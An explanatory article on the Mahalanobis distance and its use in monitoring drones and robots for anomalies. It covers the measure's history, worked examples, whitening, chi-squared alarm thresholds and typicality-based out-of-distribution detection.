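# Mahalanobis distance as a measure of typicality, and its use in monitoring autonomous systems

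## Measuring how unusual a machine's behaviour is

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a body of data, taking into account how widely the data spread and how the measured quantities vary together. It is named after the Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis (1893–1972), who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s to compare human populations. In *Mahalanobis Distance*, McLachlan describes its later use in fields including archaeology, medical diagnosis and satellite imaging. Engineers also use it to monitor autonomous systems. They record a machine while it works properly, then raise an alarm if its later behaviour lies too far from that record.

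### From a list of faults to a record of normal flight

The operator of an unmanned vehicle cannot feel a fault the way a driver feels a flat tyre, and must rely on sensors that may themselves be faulty, as Lin, Khalastchi and Kaminka point out in *Detecting Anomalies in Unmanned Vehicles Using the Mahalanobis Distance*. The commercial drone in their experiments sent more than fifty measurements to the ground ten times a second, including air pressure, heading and engine temperature.

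Khalastchi, Kaminka and colleagues (2011), in *Online Anomaly Detection in Unmanned Vehicles*, argue that nobody can foresee every fault in a robot that works in a changing environment, so rules written for each fault in advance cannot cover them all. One of their examples is an altimeter that sticks at a valid height while satellite positioning shows the drone still climbing. A rule that checks only whether the altimeter's reading is possible would miss this fault. Rules written by experts cover only what those experts have experience of. The main alternative, a detailed physical model of the vehicle, takes a lot of work to build and is only as good as its detail.

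The operator usually has hours of normal flight on record, and can measure how far the present reading lies from that record without naming any fault. This measurement does not provide a diagnosis, so a person or another program still has to find out what is wrong.

A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails. Engineers fit the monitor to recordings of normal operation, called the *reference data*. Lin and colleagues use an unbroken stretch of stable behaviour as reference data, with separate stretches for take-off, steady flight and landing, because a tilt that is ordinary in a climb may be odd in level flight. A reading counts as abnormal when its distance from the reference data exceeds a fixed *threshold*.

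### Mean, spread and correlation in five readings

The distance itself needs a few statistical terms. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the whole record of normal flight consists of these five invented readings:

| Reading | Motor speed (rpm) | Current (amperes) | Tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,900 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 10.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5,100 | 10.5 | 2 |
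| 5 | 5,100 | 10.5 | 4 |

Each row is a *vector*, an ordered list of numbers, and each column is a *signal*, one measured quantity (statisticians also call this a *dimension*). The *mean* of a signal is its average. The three means here are 5,000 rpm, 10 amperes and 3 degrees. Together they form the mean vector, which is the centre of the record.

The *variance* measures how widely a signal spreads around its mean. It is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, divided by one less than the number of readings (the usual convention when estimating from a sample). For motor speed the deviations are −100, −100, 0, 100 and 100 rpm. Their squares add up to 40,000, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 10,000 rpm squared. The square root of the variance is the *standard deviation*, here 100 rpm, which is in the same unit as the readings. The standard deviations of current and tilt are 0.5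 amperes and 1 degree.

A *z-score* expresses a deviation in standard deviations:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

A motor speed of 5,250 rpm and a current of 11.25 amperes both have a z-score of 2.5. The raw numbers can't be compared directly because they are in different units, but each reading is 2.5 standard deviations above its signal's mean.

*Covariance* measures whether two signals move together. To calculate it, we multiply each reading's deviation in one signal by its deviation in the other, add up the products and divide by 4 as before. For motor speed and current, the products are 50, 0, 0, 50 and 50, which gives a covariance of 37.5. This number is hard to interpret because it depends on the units, so we divide it by both standard deviations, 37.5 / (100 × 0.5), to get the *correlation*, 0.75. Correlation always lies between −1 and 1. Near 1, the signals rise and fall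 together; near −1, one rises as the other falls; at 0, they have no linear relation. In this record, the correlation is 0 between motor speed and tilt, and 0.25 between current and tilt.

The *covariance matrix* collects all of this in one table, with the variances on the diagonal:

| | Motor speed | Current | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor speed | 10,000 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Current | 37.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
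| Tilt | 0 | 0.125 | 1 |

A real monitor needs far more than five readings, but it too keeps a mean vector and a covariance matrix from its reference data.

### Why ordinary distance fails

The obvious way to measure how far a reading lies from the mean is the *Euclidean distance*, the straight-line distance of school geometry. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each signal. Suppose one new reading matches the mean except that the motor turns at 5,100 rpm, which gives a Euclidean distance of 100. Another matches the mean except that the drone tilts by 13 degrees, which gives a distance of 10.

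This order is wrong, because two of the five normal readings have a motor speed of 5,100 rpm, whereas a tilt of 13 degrees is ten standard deviations from normal. The order also depends on the units. If the engineer had recorded motor speed in revolutions per second, the fast motor's distance would drop from 100 to about 1.7 and the order would reverse.

Putting every signal in the same unit does not help either. In *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, Mahalanobis (1940) tabulated seven body measurements of 200 people, all in millimetres. Stature had a standard deviation of 67.65 mm, and nose breadth had one of 3.07 mm. A difference of 10 mm from the mean is therefore trivial for stature (about 0.15 standard deviations) but large for nose breadth (more than three). Averaged over the sample, stature alone accounts for about 95 per cent of the squared Euclidean distance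 from the mean, and the six measurements of the head and face account for the rest.

Dividing each deviation by its standard deviation fixes this, and it is a large part of what the Mahalanobis distance does. For a single signal, the distance is the absolute value of the z-score. With several signals, this scaling alone still ignores correlations. Suppose motor speed is one standard deviation above its mean and current is one below. Neither value is unusual by itself, but the two mostly rise and fall together in the record, so the combination is more unusual than either value. Khalastchi and colleagues illustrate the effect with two points at the same Euclidean distance from the centre of an elongated cloud of data. The point that lies off the cloud has a Mahalanobis distance of 3.68, and the one that lies along it has a distance of 1.5. The Mahalanobis formula, derived in the next section,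 accounts for correlations by using the whole covariance matrix. Simpler monitors ignore correlations and look only at the largest single deviation, or check that each signal stays within its recorded bounds (a *box monitor*).

### Where the distance came from

Mahalanobis met these problems in anthropology. Between 1916 and 1919 Nelson Annandale had Anglo-Indians measured at the Indian Museum in Calcutta, and Mahalanobis took on the analysis. The measurements were of living people, mostly young men in clerical and engineering jobs, not of skulls, as popular accounts often say. Mahalanobis wanted to know which Indian castes and tribes the group most resembled, a question that belonged to the racial anthropology of the time.

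The measure available at the time was the Coefficient of Racial Likeness, devised by the English statistician Karl Pearson. Mahalanobis (1931) explained its flaw in an earlier part of the *Anthropological Observations*. The coefficient contained a factor that grew with the number of people measured. It was a fair test of whether two groups differed at all, but a poor measure of how much, because the same difference scored higher in bigger samples. In the mid-1920s Mahalanobis dropped the factor and began work on the measure he later called D². Pearson did not accept his argument when they discussed it in London in 1927, though he later changed his own coefficient to allow for sample size. Similarly, when monitoring a machine, a longer flight log should not by itself make a reading look more unusual.

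According to a blog history, *anthropometry and anglo indians* (2011), the early version of the distance squared and summed the standardised differences but ignored correlation, a defect it shared with Pearson's coefficient. The form now in use is associated with Mahalanobis (1936), *On the generalized distance in Statistics*. By 1940 he had stated that the correlations enter the "Generalized Distance", which was why he published them for the Anglo-Indian data. Most were modest, except for the correlation between nose length and upper face length, which was 0.63 among adults. He attributed this to one length being part of the other, and many of a drone's signals overlap in a similar way.

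Mahalanobis used the quantity to measure the distance between two groups that share a covariance matrix, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mahalanobis distance*. A monitor uses nearly the same mathematics but replaces one group's mean with a single reading.

Mahalanobis's difficulties with data also apply to machines, because even a good formula can only compare things with what somebody happened to measure. He concluded that more than 70 or 80 per cent of the measurements leading anthropologists had taken on living people were probably useless for comparison, because the observers had not standardised their technique. According to *anthropometry and anglo indians*, later scholars thought his own sample came from the upper stratum of the Anglo-Indian community, and that its resemblance to higher-caste Hindus therefore held only for upper-class Anglo-Indians.

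### False alarms and missed detections

The monitor raises an alarm when a reading's distance exceeds the threshold, and it can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a normal reading, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of normal readings that the monitor flags. A *missed detection* is a fault that raises no alarm.

McLachlan explains the distance with two bell curves whose means are one unit apart, an example that also shows how the two errors arise. In a monitor, one curve could represent normal readings of a signal and the other readings under a particular fault, with the threshold halfway between the means. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the monitor flags about 31 per cent of normal readings and misses about 31 per cent of faulty ones. If both standard deviations are halved, both figures fall to about 16 per cent, because the means are still one unit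 apart but that unit is now two standard deviations. How well the curves can be told apart depends on the number of standard deviations between their means.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more faults. In the narrower case, raising it to the mean of the faulty readings cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent, but the monitor then misses half the faults.

Even a 2 per cent false alarm rate may be too high. A drone that reports ten times a second produces 36,000 readings an hour, so a monitor that judged each one separately at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise 360 false alarms an hour. Operators would soon ignore it, as Khalastchi and colleagues warn. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want designers to specify the rates of false alarms and missed detections as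 numbers, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. The false alarm rate is easier to estimate, because normal flights are on record. Estimating the rate of missed detections requires examples of faults, and this approach is used because nobody has a complete set of them.

### Typical is not the same as safe

A reading is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlike the data engineers used to train the system or fit its monitor. Hodge and colleagues use the term broadly to cover what other authors call anomalies, outliers or novelties. Examples include a Chinese traffic sign seen by a car developed for European roads, fog thicker than the designers expected, and images from a camera whose mounting has worked loose. A reading is *typical* if it resembles most of the reference data.

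Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how harmful. Suppose the drone is flying level towards a power line at 5,000 rpm, drawing 10 amperes, tilted by 3 degrees. Every z-score is zero, so the Mahalanobis distance is also zero. A moment later, the drone banks to 30 degrees and misses the line. Its tilt is now 27 standard deviations from the mean, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the manoeuvre prevented a collision.

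Adding a signal for the distance to the nearest obstacle would help with the power line, but the calculation would still not measure danger, because it has no term for damage or injury. It also squares each deviation, so an obstacle much farther away than usual adds as much to the result as one that is closer than usual by the same amount.

The reference data can also include faulty behaviour. The method of Khalastchi and colleagues can use a moving window of the drone's most recent readings as its reference data, on the assumption that these readings are free of faults. If a fault goes unnoticed for long enough, it becomes part of the reference data and the faulty behaviour is then measured as typical.

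Machine learning systems can also make errors on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign detector that has failed to learn a particular traffic sign because of how its developers tuned the training. If pictures of that sign look just like the training images, their distance from the training data will be small, but the detector will still get them wrong. For safety-critical systems, they recommend running out-of-distribution detection alongside other checks, including checks on data flow, the model's response time and its conclusions.

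## How the distance accounts for correlated signals

The Mahalanobis distance D of a new reading from the reference data is the square root of

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new reading, a column of numbers with one entry for each signal, and μ (mu) is the mean vector of the reference data, so x − μ is the column of deviations. Σ (capital sigma) is the covariance matrix, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, which undoes multiplication by Σ much as multiplying by 1/5 undoes multiplying by 5. The raised T, for *transpose*, turns the column of deviations into a row, so the whole product is a single number.

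With one signal, Σ is the variance σ² and its inverse is 1/σ², so D² = (x − μ)²/σ² and D is the absolute value of the z-score. With several uncorrelated signals, Σ has zeros off the diagonal, and its inverse has 1/variance for each signal on the diagonal. D² is then the sum of the squared z-scores.

When signals are correlated, the inverse also has entries off the diagonal, and these multiply the deviation of one signal by the deviation of another. For two signals with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ (rho), the formula works out as

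D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If ρ is positive, the middle term lowers D² when the two signals deviate in the same direction and raises it when they deviate in opposite directions.

### Two points at a correlation of 0.9

Two signals, such as the standardised speeds of two wheels on the same robot, might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. At both (2, 2) and (2, −2), each signal is two standard deviations from its mean, and the point's Euclidean distance from the mean is about 2.83.

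- For (2, 2), D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 0.8/0.19 ≈ 4.2, so D ≈ 2.05.
- For (2, −2), D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 15.2/0.19 = 80, so D ≈ 8.94.

Without the correlation, D² would be 8 in both cases. Two fast wheels are less unusual than a D² of 8 suggests, because the wheels usually speed up together. One fast wheel and one slow one rarely occur together in the reference data.

Factory engineers know this problem from control charts, which plot one signal over time between an upper and a lower limit. *Extensions to Regression Adjustment Techniques in Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (Hauck, 1997) reproduces an example with two such charts. Every point on both charts is inside the limits, but a plot of one signal against the other shows one record well away from the line that the rest follow.

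### Whitening

The shape of the data helps explain these results. The reference readings form an elongated cloud along the diagonal on which both signals rise together. The *principal axes* of the cloud are the direction in which it is widest and the direction at right angles to that. (In general, there is one axis per signal.) Here the long axis runs through (1, 1), with a variance of 1.9 along it, and the short axis runs through (1, −1), with a variance of 0.1. The axes are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

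*Whitening* rotates the coordinates to line up with these axes, then divides each coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis. This turns the elongated cloud into a round one, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. D is a point's Euclidean distance from the centre of the round cloud.

Both example points lie exactly on an axis, 2.83 from the mean. The point (2, 2) is on the long axis, where the standard deviation is 1.38, and 2.83/1.38 ≈ 2.05. The point (2, −2) is on the short axis, where the standard deviation is 0.316, and 2.83/0.316 ≈ 8.94. For any number of signals,

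D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + …

where y₁ is the reading's deviation along the first axis, λ₁ is the variance along that axis, and so on.

There is more than one way to whiten data, because whitened data stays white when rotated. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that a matrix W whitens the data if WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and that infinitely many matrices meet this condition, all differing by a rotation. They all give the same D. The squared length of W(x − μ) is (x − μ)ᵀWᵀW(x − μ), which equals D² because WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. However, the meaning of the whitened coordinates depends on the choice of W. The version based on principal axes captures as much of the original variation as possible in the first few coordinates. Another version, W = Σ^(−1/2), keeps the whitened signals as close as possible to the original ones, which may help an engineer decide which sensor to inspect.

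### Predicting one signal from another

The same numbers can be calculated without geometry. Suppose a monitor scores the first signal alone, then uses it to predict the second. With a correlation of 0.9, the best straight-line prediction is 0.9 times the first signal, so a first signal of 2 predicts a second signal of 1.8. Over the reference data, the prediction errors have a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or a standard deviation of about 0.436.

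At (2, 2) the prediction is off by 0.2, which is less than half a standard deviation. At (2, −2) it is off by 3.8, or 8.7 standard deviations. D² is the squared z-score of the first signal plus the square of this scaled error:

- (2, 2): 4 + 0.2²/0.19 ≈ 4 + 0.2 = 4.2
- (2, −2): 4 + 3.8²/0.19 = 4 + 76 = 80

This works for any correlation because z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂² equals (1 − ρ²)z₁² + (z₂ − ρz₁)². Dividing by 1 − ρ² gives

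D² = z₁² + (z₂ − ρz₁)²/(1 − ρ²)

The stuck altimeter described earlier would cause a large prediction error of this kind.

With more signals, the calculation predicts each one from all those before it. Consider the drone from the five-reading record, now with its motor at 5,100 rpm, a current of 9.5 amperes and a tilt of 3 degrees:

| Signal | Predicted from | Prediction | Actual value | Standard deviation of errors | Squared scaled error |
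|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor speed | its own mean | 5,000 rpm | 5,100 rpm | 100 rpm | 1.00 |
| Current | motor speed | 10.375 A | 9.5 A | 0.331 A | 7.00 |
| Tilt | motor speed and current | 2 degrees | 3 degrees | 0.926 degrees | 1.17 |

The total, D², is about 9.17, although no signal is more than one standard deviation from its mean. If the current had been 10.5 amperes, D² would have been 1.17. Tilt adds to the total even though it is exactly average, because in this record a low current at high motor speed goes with a smaller tilt.

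This calculation is a form of whitening. It uses the *Cholesky factor* of the covariance matrix Σ, a matrix C with zeros above its diagonal for which CCᵀ = Σ. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) proves that D is the length of the vector C⁻¹(x − μ). *Recursive moment updates for scalable Bayesian nonparametric regression* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed data, the entries of this vector are the scaled prediction errors. The diagonal entries of C are the standard deviations of the unscaled errors. *Embracing Discrete Search* (2025) proves this without assuming that the data are normally distributed, so splitting the distance into prediction errors does not depend on that assumption.

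Adding signals can never lower D², because each new signal adds a squared term, which cannot be negative. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) derives this result from the inverse of the covariance matrix.

The split can also help to explain an alarm. Quality control engineers call the same formula Hotelling's T² and have long complained that its alarms do not show what went wrong. In 1995, Mason, Tracy and Young proposed dividing T² into independent parts of this kind to find the signal responsible. However, the parts depend on the order of the signals. In the drone example, tilt contributes 0 instead of 1.17 if it comes first, while the total stays at 9.17. For the point (2, −2), the split is 4 + 76 whichever signal comes first, so it shows that the two wheels do not match but not which one is at fault.

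### Changes of units and coordinates

D does not change if an engineer converts the signals to other units, or replaces them with any other set of linear combinations from which the originals can be recovered. To prove this, let the new signals be y = Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed offset. The mean becomes Aμ + b, so the deviations become A(x − μ) and the offset cancels. The covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. The squared distance in the new coordinates is therefore

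(x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ A⁻¹A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

because Aᵀ cancels its own inverse and so does A. For example, if the second wheel's speed is recorded in units a tenth as large, the point (2, −2) becomes (2, −20). The second variance becomes 100 and the covariance becomes 9, and D² is still (400 + 720 + 400)/19 = 80.

The distance therefore avoids the units problem of Euclidean distance, so nobody has to choose units or weights for fifty different sensors. The offset b covers the shift in conversions such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. A covers rotations, so the distance is the same whether a motion sensor records acceleration along the drone's body or along axes at 45 degrees to it. Separate z-scores are also unaffected by a change of units, but a rotation changes them.

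The proof requires the same change to the reading, the mean and the covariance matrix. If a technician replaces a sensor with one that reports in different units without updating the stored mean and covariance, the monitor will probably raise an alarm at once. The result also does not cover non-linear conversions, such as taking the logarithm of a signal. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon, 2024) extends the proof to data with infinitely many dimensions, such as a whole recording treated as one continuous curve. Earlier work on such curves had proved the result only for transformations that preserve lengths, such as rotations.

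### Directions in which the data barely vary

Dividing by the variance along each axis gives very large weight to directions in which the reference data hardly vary. A squared deviation along the short axis counts 19 times as much as one along the long axis at a correlation of 0.9, and 199 times as much at 0.99. At the higher correlation, the point (0.3, −0.3) has a D² of 18, while (2, 2) has a D² of about 4, so a disagreement that may be only sensor noise increases the distance more than a large change in both signals.

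This weighting is sometimes well suited to monitoring. In *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, Tonini, Vandin and colleagues (2024) apply the distance to a machine that makes tissue paper. They point out that ordinary operating conditions account for most of the variation in such data. If the reference data cover those conditions, the distance rises slowly as readings vary with them and steeply when a reading departs in some other direction.

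In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested the distance on an image classifier, a neural network that sorted pictures into ten kinds of object. They treated the 512 values in its last internal layer as signals and measured how well the distance to the nearest category mean separated ordinary pictures from photographs of house numbers. The score is the chance that a random house number gets a larger distance than a random ordinary picture, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The distance scored 88.09 per cent when computed on only the nine widest axes, which held about 70 per cent of the variance, and 94.05 per cent on the other 503, slightly more than on all 512 together (93.92 per cent). Yet those 503 axes were nearly useless for sorting the pictures. A classifier that used only them was right 20.5 per cent of the time, compared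 with 94.1 per cent for one that used the first nine.

*MaRS* (2026) found that, relative to normal variation, unfamiliar medical images deviated 1.64 times as much along the narrow axes as along the wide ones. But when Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) tested many image networks in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, the useful axes differed between networks. Some needed only a few wide axes to detect unfamiliar images, while at least one relied mostly on the narrow axes.

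The very narrowest axes may contain little except noise, and their near-zero variances are hard to estimate from limited data, which makes their large weights unreliable. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) kept only enough axes to cover 95 or 99 per cent of the variance. This beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. The improvement over the full distance was 1.7 to 7.8 percentage points on the largest set of pictures, but about one point or less on the other three. This is consistent with Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, because their nine axes left out 30 per cent of the variance, far more than Bolluyt and Comaniciu discarded.

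Dropping redundant signals can remove the relation that the monitor is meant to check. The paper machine had 119 signals, many of them nearly redundant, so Tonini and colleagues repeatedly dropped the signal that the others predicted best, until every signal's *variance inflation factor*, 1/(1 − R²), was below 5. Here R² is the share of a signal's variance that the others predict. For the two wheels, R² is 0.81 and the factor is about 5.3, so this rule would drop one wheel's signal. D² would then be 4 for both (2, 2) and (2, −2).

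If the correlation is exactly 1, the variance along the short axis is zero and Σ has no inverse. A common substitute, the *pseudo-inverse*, ignores any direction with no variance, so it gives (2, −2) a distance of zero even though the two wheels disagree. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this problem and an alternative that sets the distance to infinity whenever a reading deviates in a direction in which the reference data never varied. This catches the fault, but any rounding error in that direction also triggers an alarm.

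### Curved relations

Covariance measures only the linear relation between two signals. Suppose a drone inspects a mast by circling it at a radius of 10 metres, and the monitor reads its position east and north of the mast. Over many full circles at a steady speed, the drone's mean position is the mast. Each signal has a variance of 50 square metres, and their correlation is 0, even though the position east determines the position north except for its sign. Every normal reading has D² = 10²/50 = 2. If the drone flies into the mast, D falls to 0, the lowest possible value. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* also uses points on a circle to show why distance from the mean can fail.

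An engineer who knows about the circle can add the distance from the mast as a third signal. If this distance normally has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a collision is 20 standard deviations from the mean and adds about 400 to D². A 1999 paper on factory monitoring, *Improving the sensitivity of the T-2 statistic in multivariate process control*, describes a related improvement to T², which contains the errors from predicting one signal from the others. If the prediction model has the wrong form, a better one can make T² more sensitive.

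When nobody knows the shape of the relation, the monitor can measure the distance to the nearest reference reading instead of to the mean, still scaled by the covariance matrix. A drone at the mast is 10 metres from every reference reading, whereas a drone on its usual circle is close to many of them. Zozoulenko and colleagues compared the two approaches on 12 real-world collections of time series, after transforming the data with non-linear functions, and the nearest-reading version performed better overall. For this version, the monitor must store the reference readings as well as their mean and covariance matrix.

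## From distance to typicality: frequency, probability and alarm thresholds

In the drone example, a low current at a high motor speed gave a D² of about 9.17. Whether that reading should trigger an alarm depends on how often normal readings lie at least as far from the mean. If the reference data follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to several signals), the engineer can look up this frequency in a standard table. Otherwise, the engineer has to count how many of the reference readings lie at least that far out.

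### Common and rare variation

Every reading enters the mean and the covariance matrix once, so a value that occurs a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of a value that occurs once. D is therefore *frequency-sensitive*, meaning that it depends on how often values occurred in the reference data, not only on whether they occurred.

A signal with two possible values shows the effect. Suppose a signal is 1 while the drone's landing gear is down and 0 while it is up, and the gear is down in a share p of the reference data. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so a reading of 1 has

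D² = (1 − p)² / (p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p

For a gear-down reading, D is 1 if the gear is down half the time, 3 if it is down in 10 per cent of readings, and about 9.95 if it is down in 1 per cent. A scale based on the recorded range would not reflect this difference, because the range runs from 0 to 1 in all three cases.

The squared distances of the reference readings also add up to a fixed total, d(n − 1) for n readings of d signals. The five invented drone readings have squared distances of 2, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 and 2, which add up to 12, or 3 × 4. The average D² of a reference reading is therefore close to the number of signals, however the data are distributed. When one kind of variation becomes more common, each instance of it adds less to the total.

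A rare but harmless manoeuvre can therefore have a large distance. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a different score, the uncertainty of a neural network that predicts a two-armed robot's next sensor readings. The score tended to rise when the robot tried to grab a cable, which was normal behaviour but made up only a small part of the training data. Adding more recordings of a manoeuvre to the reference data would lower its Mahalanobis distance, whether or not the manoeuvre was safe.

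### Equal distance means equal density in a Gaussian

The *probability density* at a point is the probability per unit of volume around it. For a Gaussian distribution with d signals, it is

p(x) = exp(−D²/2) / √((2π)^d det Σ)

where det Σ, the determinant of the covariance matrix, measures the overall spread. The reading x appears only in D, so two readings with the same D have the same density, and a larger D always means a lower one. For the two wheels with a correlation of 0.9, D² is about 4.2 at (2, 2) and 80 at (2, −2). The density at the second point is lower by a factor of e^37.9, or about 3 × 10^16.

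This link depends on the Gaussian assumption, and it fails in cases such as the drone circling a mast.

### The chi-squared threshold

D² is the sum of the squares of the d whitened coordinates, so exp(−D²/2) splits into a product with one factor for each coordinate:

exp(−y₁²/2) × exp(−y₂²/2) × …

Because the density factors in this way, the variables are independent. D² is therefore the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so it has a *chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom*. The mean of this distribution is d and its standard deviation is √(2d).

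With two signals, the density after whitening at distance r from the centre is exp(−r²/2)/2π, and a thin ring at that distance has a circumference of 2πr. The probability of landing in the ring is their product, r exp(−r²/2), times the ring's width. Adding up all the rings beyond r gives exp(−r²/2). Since D² = r², a share exp(−t/2) of normal readings has a D² above the threshold t. Setting this share to 1 per cent gives t = −2 ln 0.01 = 9.21.

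Dennison, Stacey and D'Amico (2022), in *Autonomous Asteroid Characterization Through Nanosatellite Swarming*, use this formula to reject outliers when a simulated swarm of small satellites tracks landmarks on the asteroid Eros. Other numbers of signals need a table or a computer:

| Signals | 99% threshold for D² | 99% threshold for D | Normal readings with D above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.63 | 2.58 | 0.27% |
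| 2 | 9.21 | 3.03 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 4.82 | 53% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 11.65 | almost all |

The last column shows results for the "three sigma" rule, which raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from its mean. The rule works for one signal, where D is the absolute z-score. Each further signal adds a squared term that averages 1 to D², so D tends to grow for normal readings while the limit stays at 3. With ten signals, the rule flags more than half of normal readings.

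For the drone's three signals, the 99 per cent threshold for D² is 11.3. The low-current reading has a D² of 9.17, so it would not raise an alarm at this setting. If the readings were Gaussian with the mean and covariance calculated earlier, about 2.7 per cent of normal readings would exceed 9.17.

A three-sigma rule can still work if the engineer applies it to the distance itself. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, compute the distances of the reference images, then set control limits from the mean and standard deviation of those distances. For 100 Gaussian signals, the distance D averages about 10 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the three-sigma upper limit is near 12.1.

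### The empty centre

With 100 signals, D² averages 100 for normal readings. Fewer than 1 per cent of these readings fall below 70, and 1 per cent lie above 135.8, so about 98 per cent have a D between 8.4 and 11.7. Normal readings form a thin shell around the mean, and practically none are near the mean.

When there are many signals, few readings fall near the mean, even though the density is highest there, because the region around it has very little volume. The probability that a reading lies in a thin shell of radius r is the density there multiplied by the shell's volume, which grows as r^(d−1). With 100 signals, moving from r = 1 to r = 2 divides the density by about 4.5 but multiplies the volume by 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. The product, proportional to r^99 exp(−r²/2), keeps rising until r = √99 ≈ 9.95.

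*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) illustrates this with a United States Air Force study in which Gilbert Daniels found that none of 4,063 men was close to average on all ten body measurements. Vowels also standardised the answers of 6,811 people to 58 survey questions about politics and values. Their average distance from the mean grew roughly as the square root of the number of questions, even though many answers were correlated and some were far from Gaussian. The distances varied widely, which shows that real data need not form a shell as thin as the Gaussian one.

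Information theorists call the region where readings concentrate the *typical set*. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use the standard definition: a point is typical if its −log p(x) is within a small margin ε of the *entropy*, which is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. For a Gaussian, −log p(x) is D²/2 plus a constant, and its average is d/2 plus the same constant. The constants cancel, so the condition is

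|D² − d| / 2 ≤ ε

The typical set therefore excludes readings with D² far below d as well as far above it. At the mean, D² is 0 and the left-hand side is d/2, or 50 with 100 signals.

### When a reading is too average

An alarm that triggers only when D is large cannot detect a reading that is too close to the mean. If a software fault replaced the live values of all 100 signals with their long-run averages, D would fall to 0 and the monitor would record the most normal reading possible.

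A second, lower threshold would catch this. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1 per cent, the engineer can allow half a per cent on each side, which for 100 signals means setting off an alarm when D² is below 67.3 or above 140.2. If the signals are uncorrelated and 50 of them freeze at their means, D² averages 50, and the lower threshold flags about 95 per cent of readings. If only ten freeze, it flags about 4 per cent. When signals are correlated, freezing can instead raise D, because a frozen signal that normally moves with live ones causes large prediction errors.

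Vowels tested the idea on 1,400 simulated points, each with 20 signals, and placed 15 of the points very close to the mean. A typicality test flagged all 15, and an alarm on large Mahalanobis distances flagged none. This shows that the mechanism works, but Vowels chose the faults to suit the test.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted a Gaussian to the pixels of ordinary pictures and used it to try to pick out photographs of house numbers. Ranking by low density, which for a Gaussian is the same as ranking by large D, scored 2 per cent on a scale where guessing scores 50, because nearly all the house numbers were closer to the mean than the ordinary pictures were. Kamoi and Kobayashi's score of about 94 per cent on house numbers came from the internal values of a trained classifier rather than pixels, so the choice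 of signals made a large difference.

Wang and colleagues also ranked pictures by how far their log density lay from the normal median in either direction. This raised the score on house numbers to 76 per cent. Across six pairs of picture collections, the two-sided ranking did much better than the one-sided ranking in four and slightly worse in two. When the unfamiliar pictures were photographs of faces, for example, it scored 69 per cent, compared with 77 for the one-sided ranking.

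There are good reasons to omit the lower threshold from some monitors. With one signal, the lowest half per cent of distances comes from readings within 0.006 standard deviations of the mean, and nothing is wrong with those. A small D may also be desirable. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, recommends one-sided tests for systems that predict their own errors, such as a robot estimating its position near a cliff. The robot could go over the edge if its errors are larger than predicted, but is only more cautious than necessary if they are smaller. For a drone with 100 sensors, the lower threshold seems worth having, but crossing it should probably trigger a sensor check before any drastic action such as landing.

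Even two thresholds miss some very strange readings, because these can still lie on the shell. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the whitened signals repeat the same two values, with squares that average 1, so D² is exactly d, as in a perfectly typical reading. They proposed testing the whitened values for such repetition, and the test scored 95 per cent on the house numbers. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on video models for testing robots, makes the related point that a typical sample must match the distribution on several statistics, not only likelihood.

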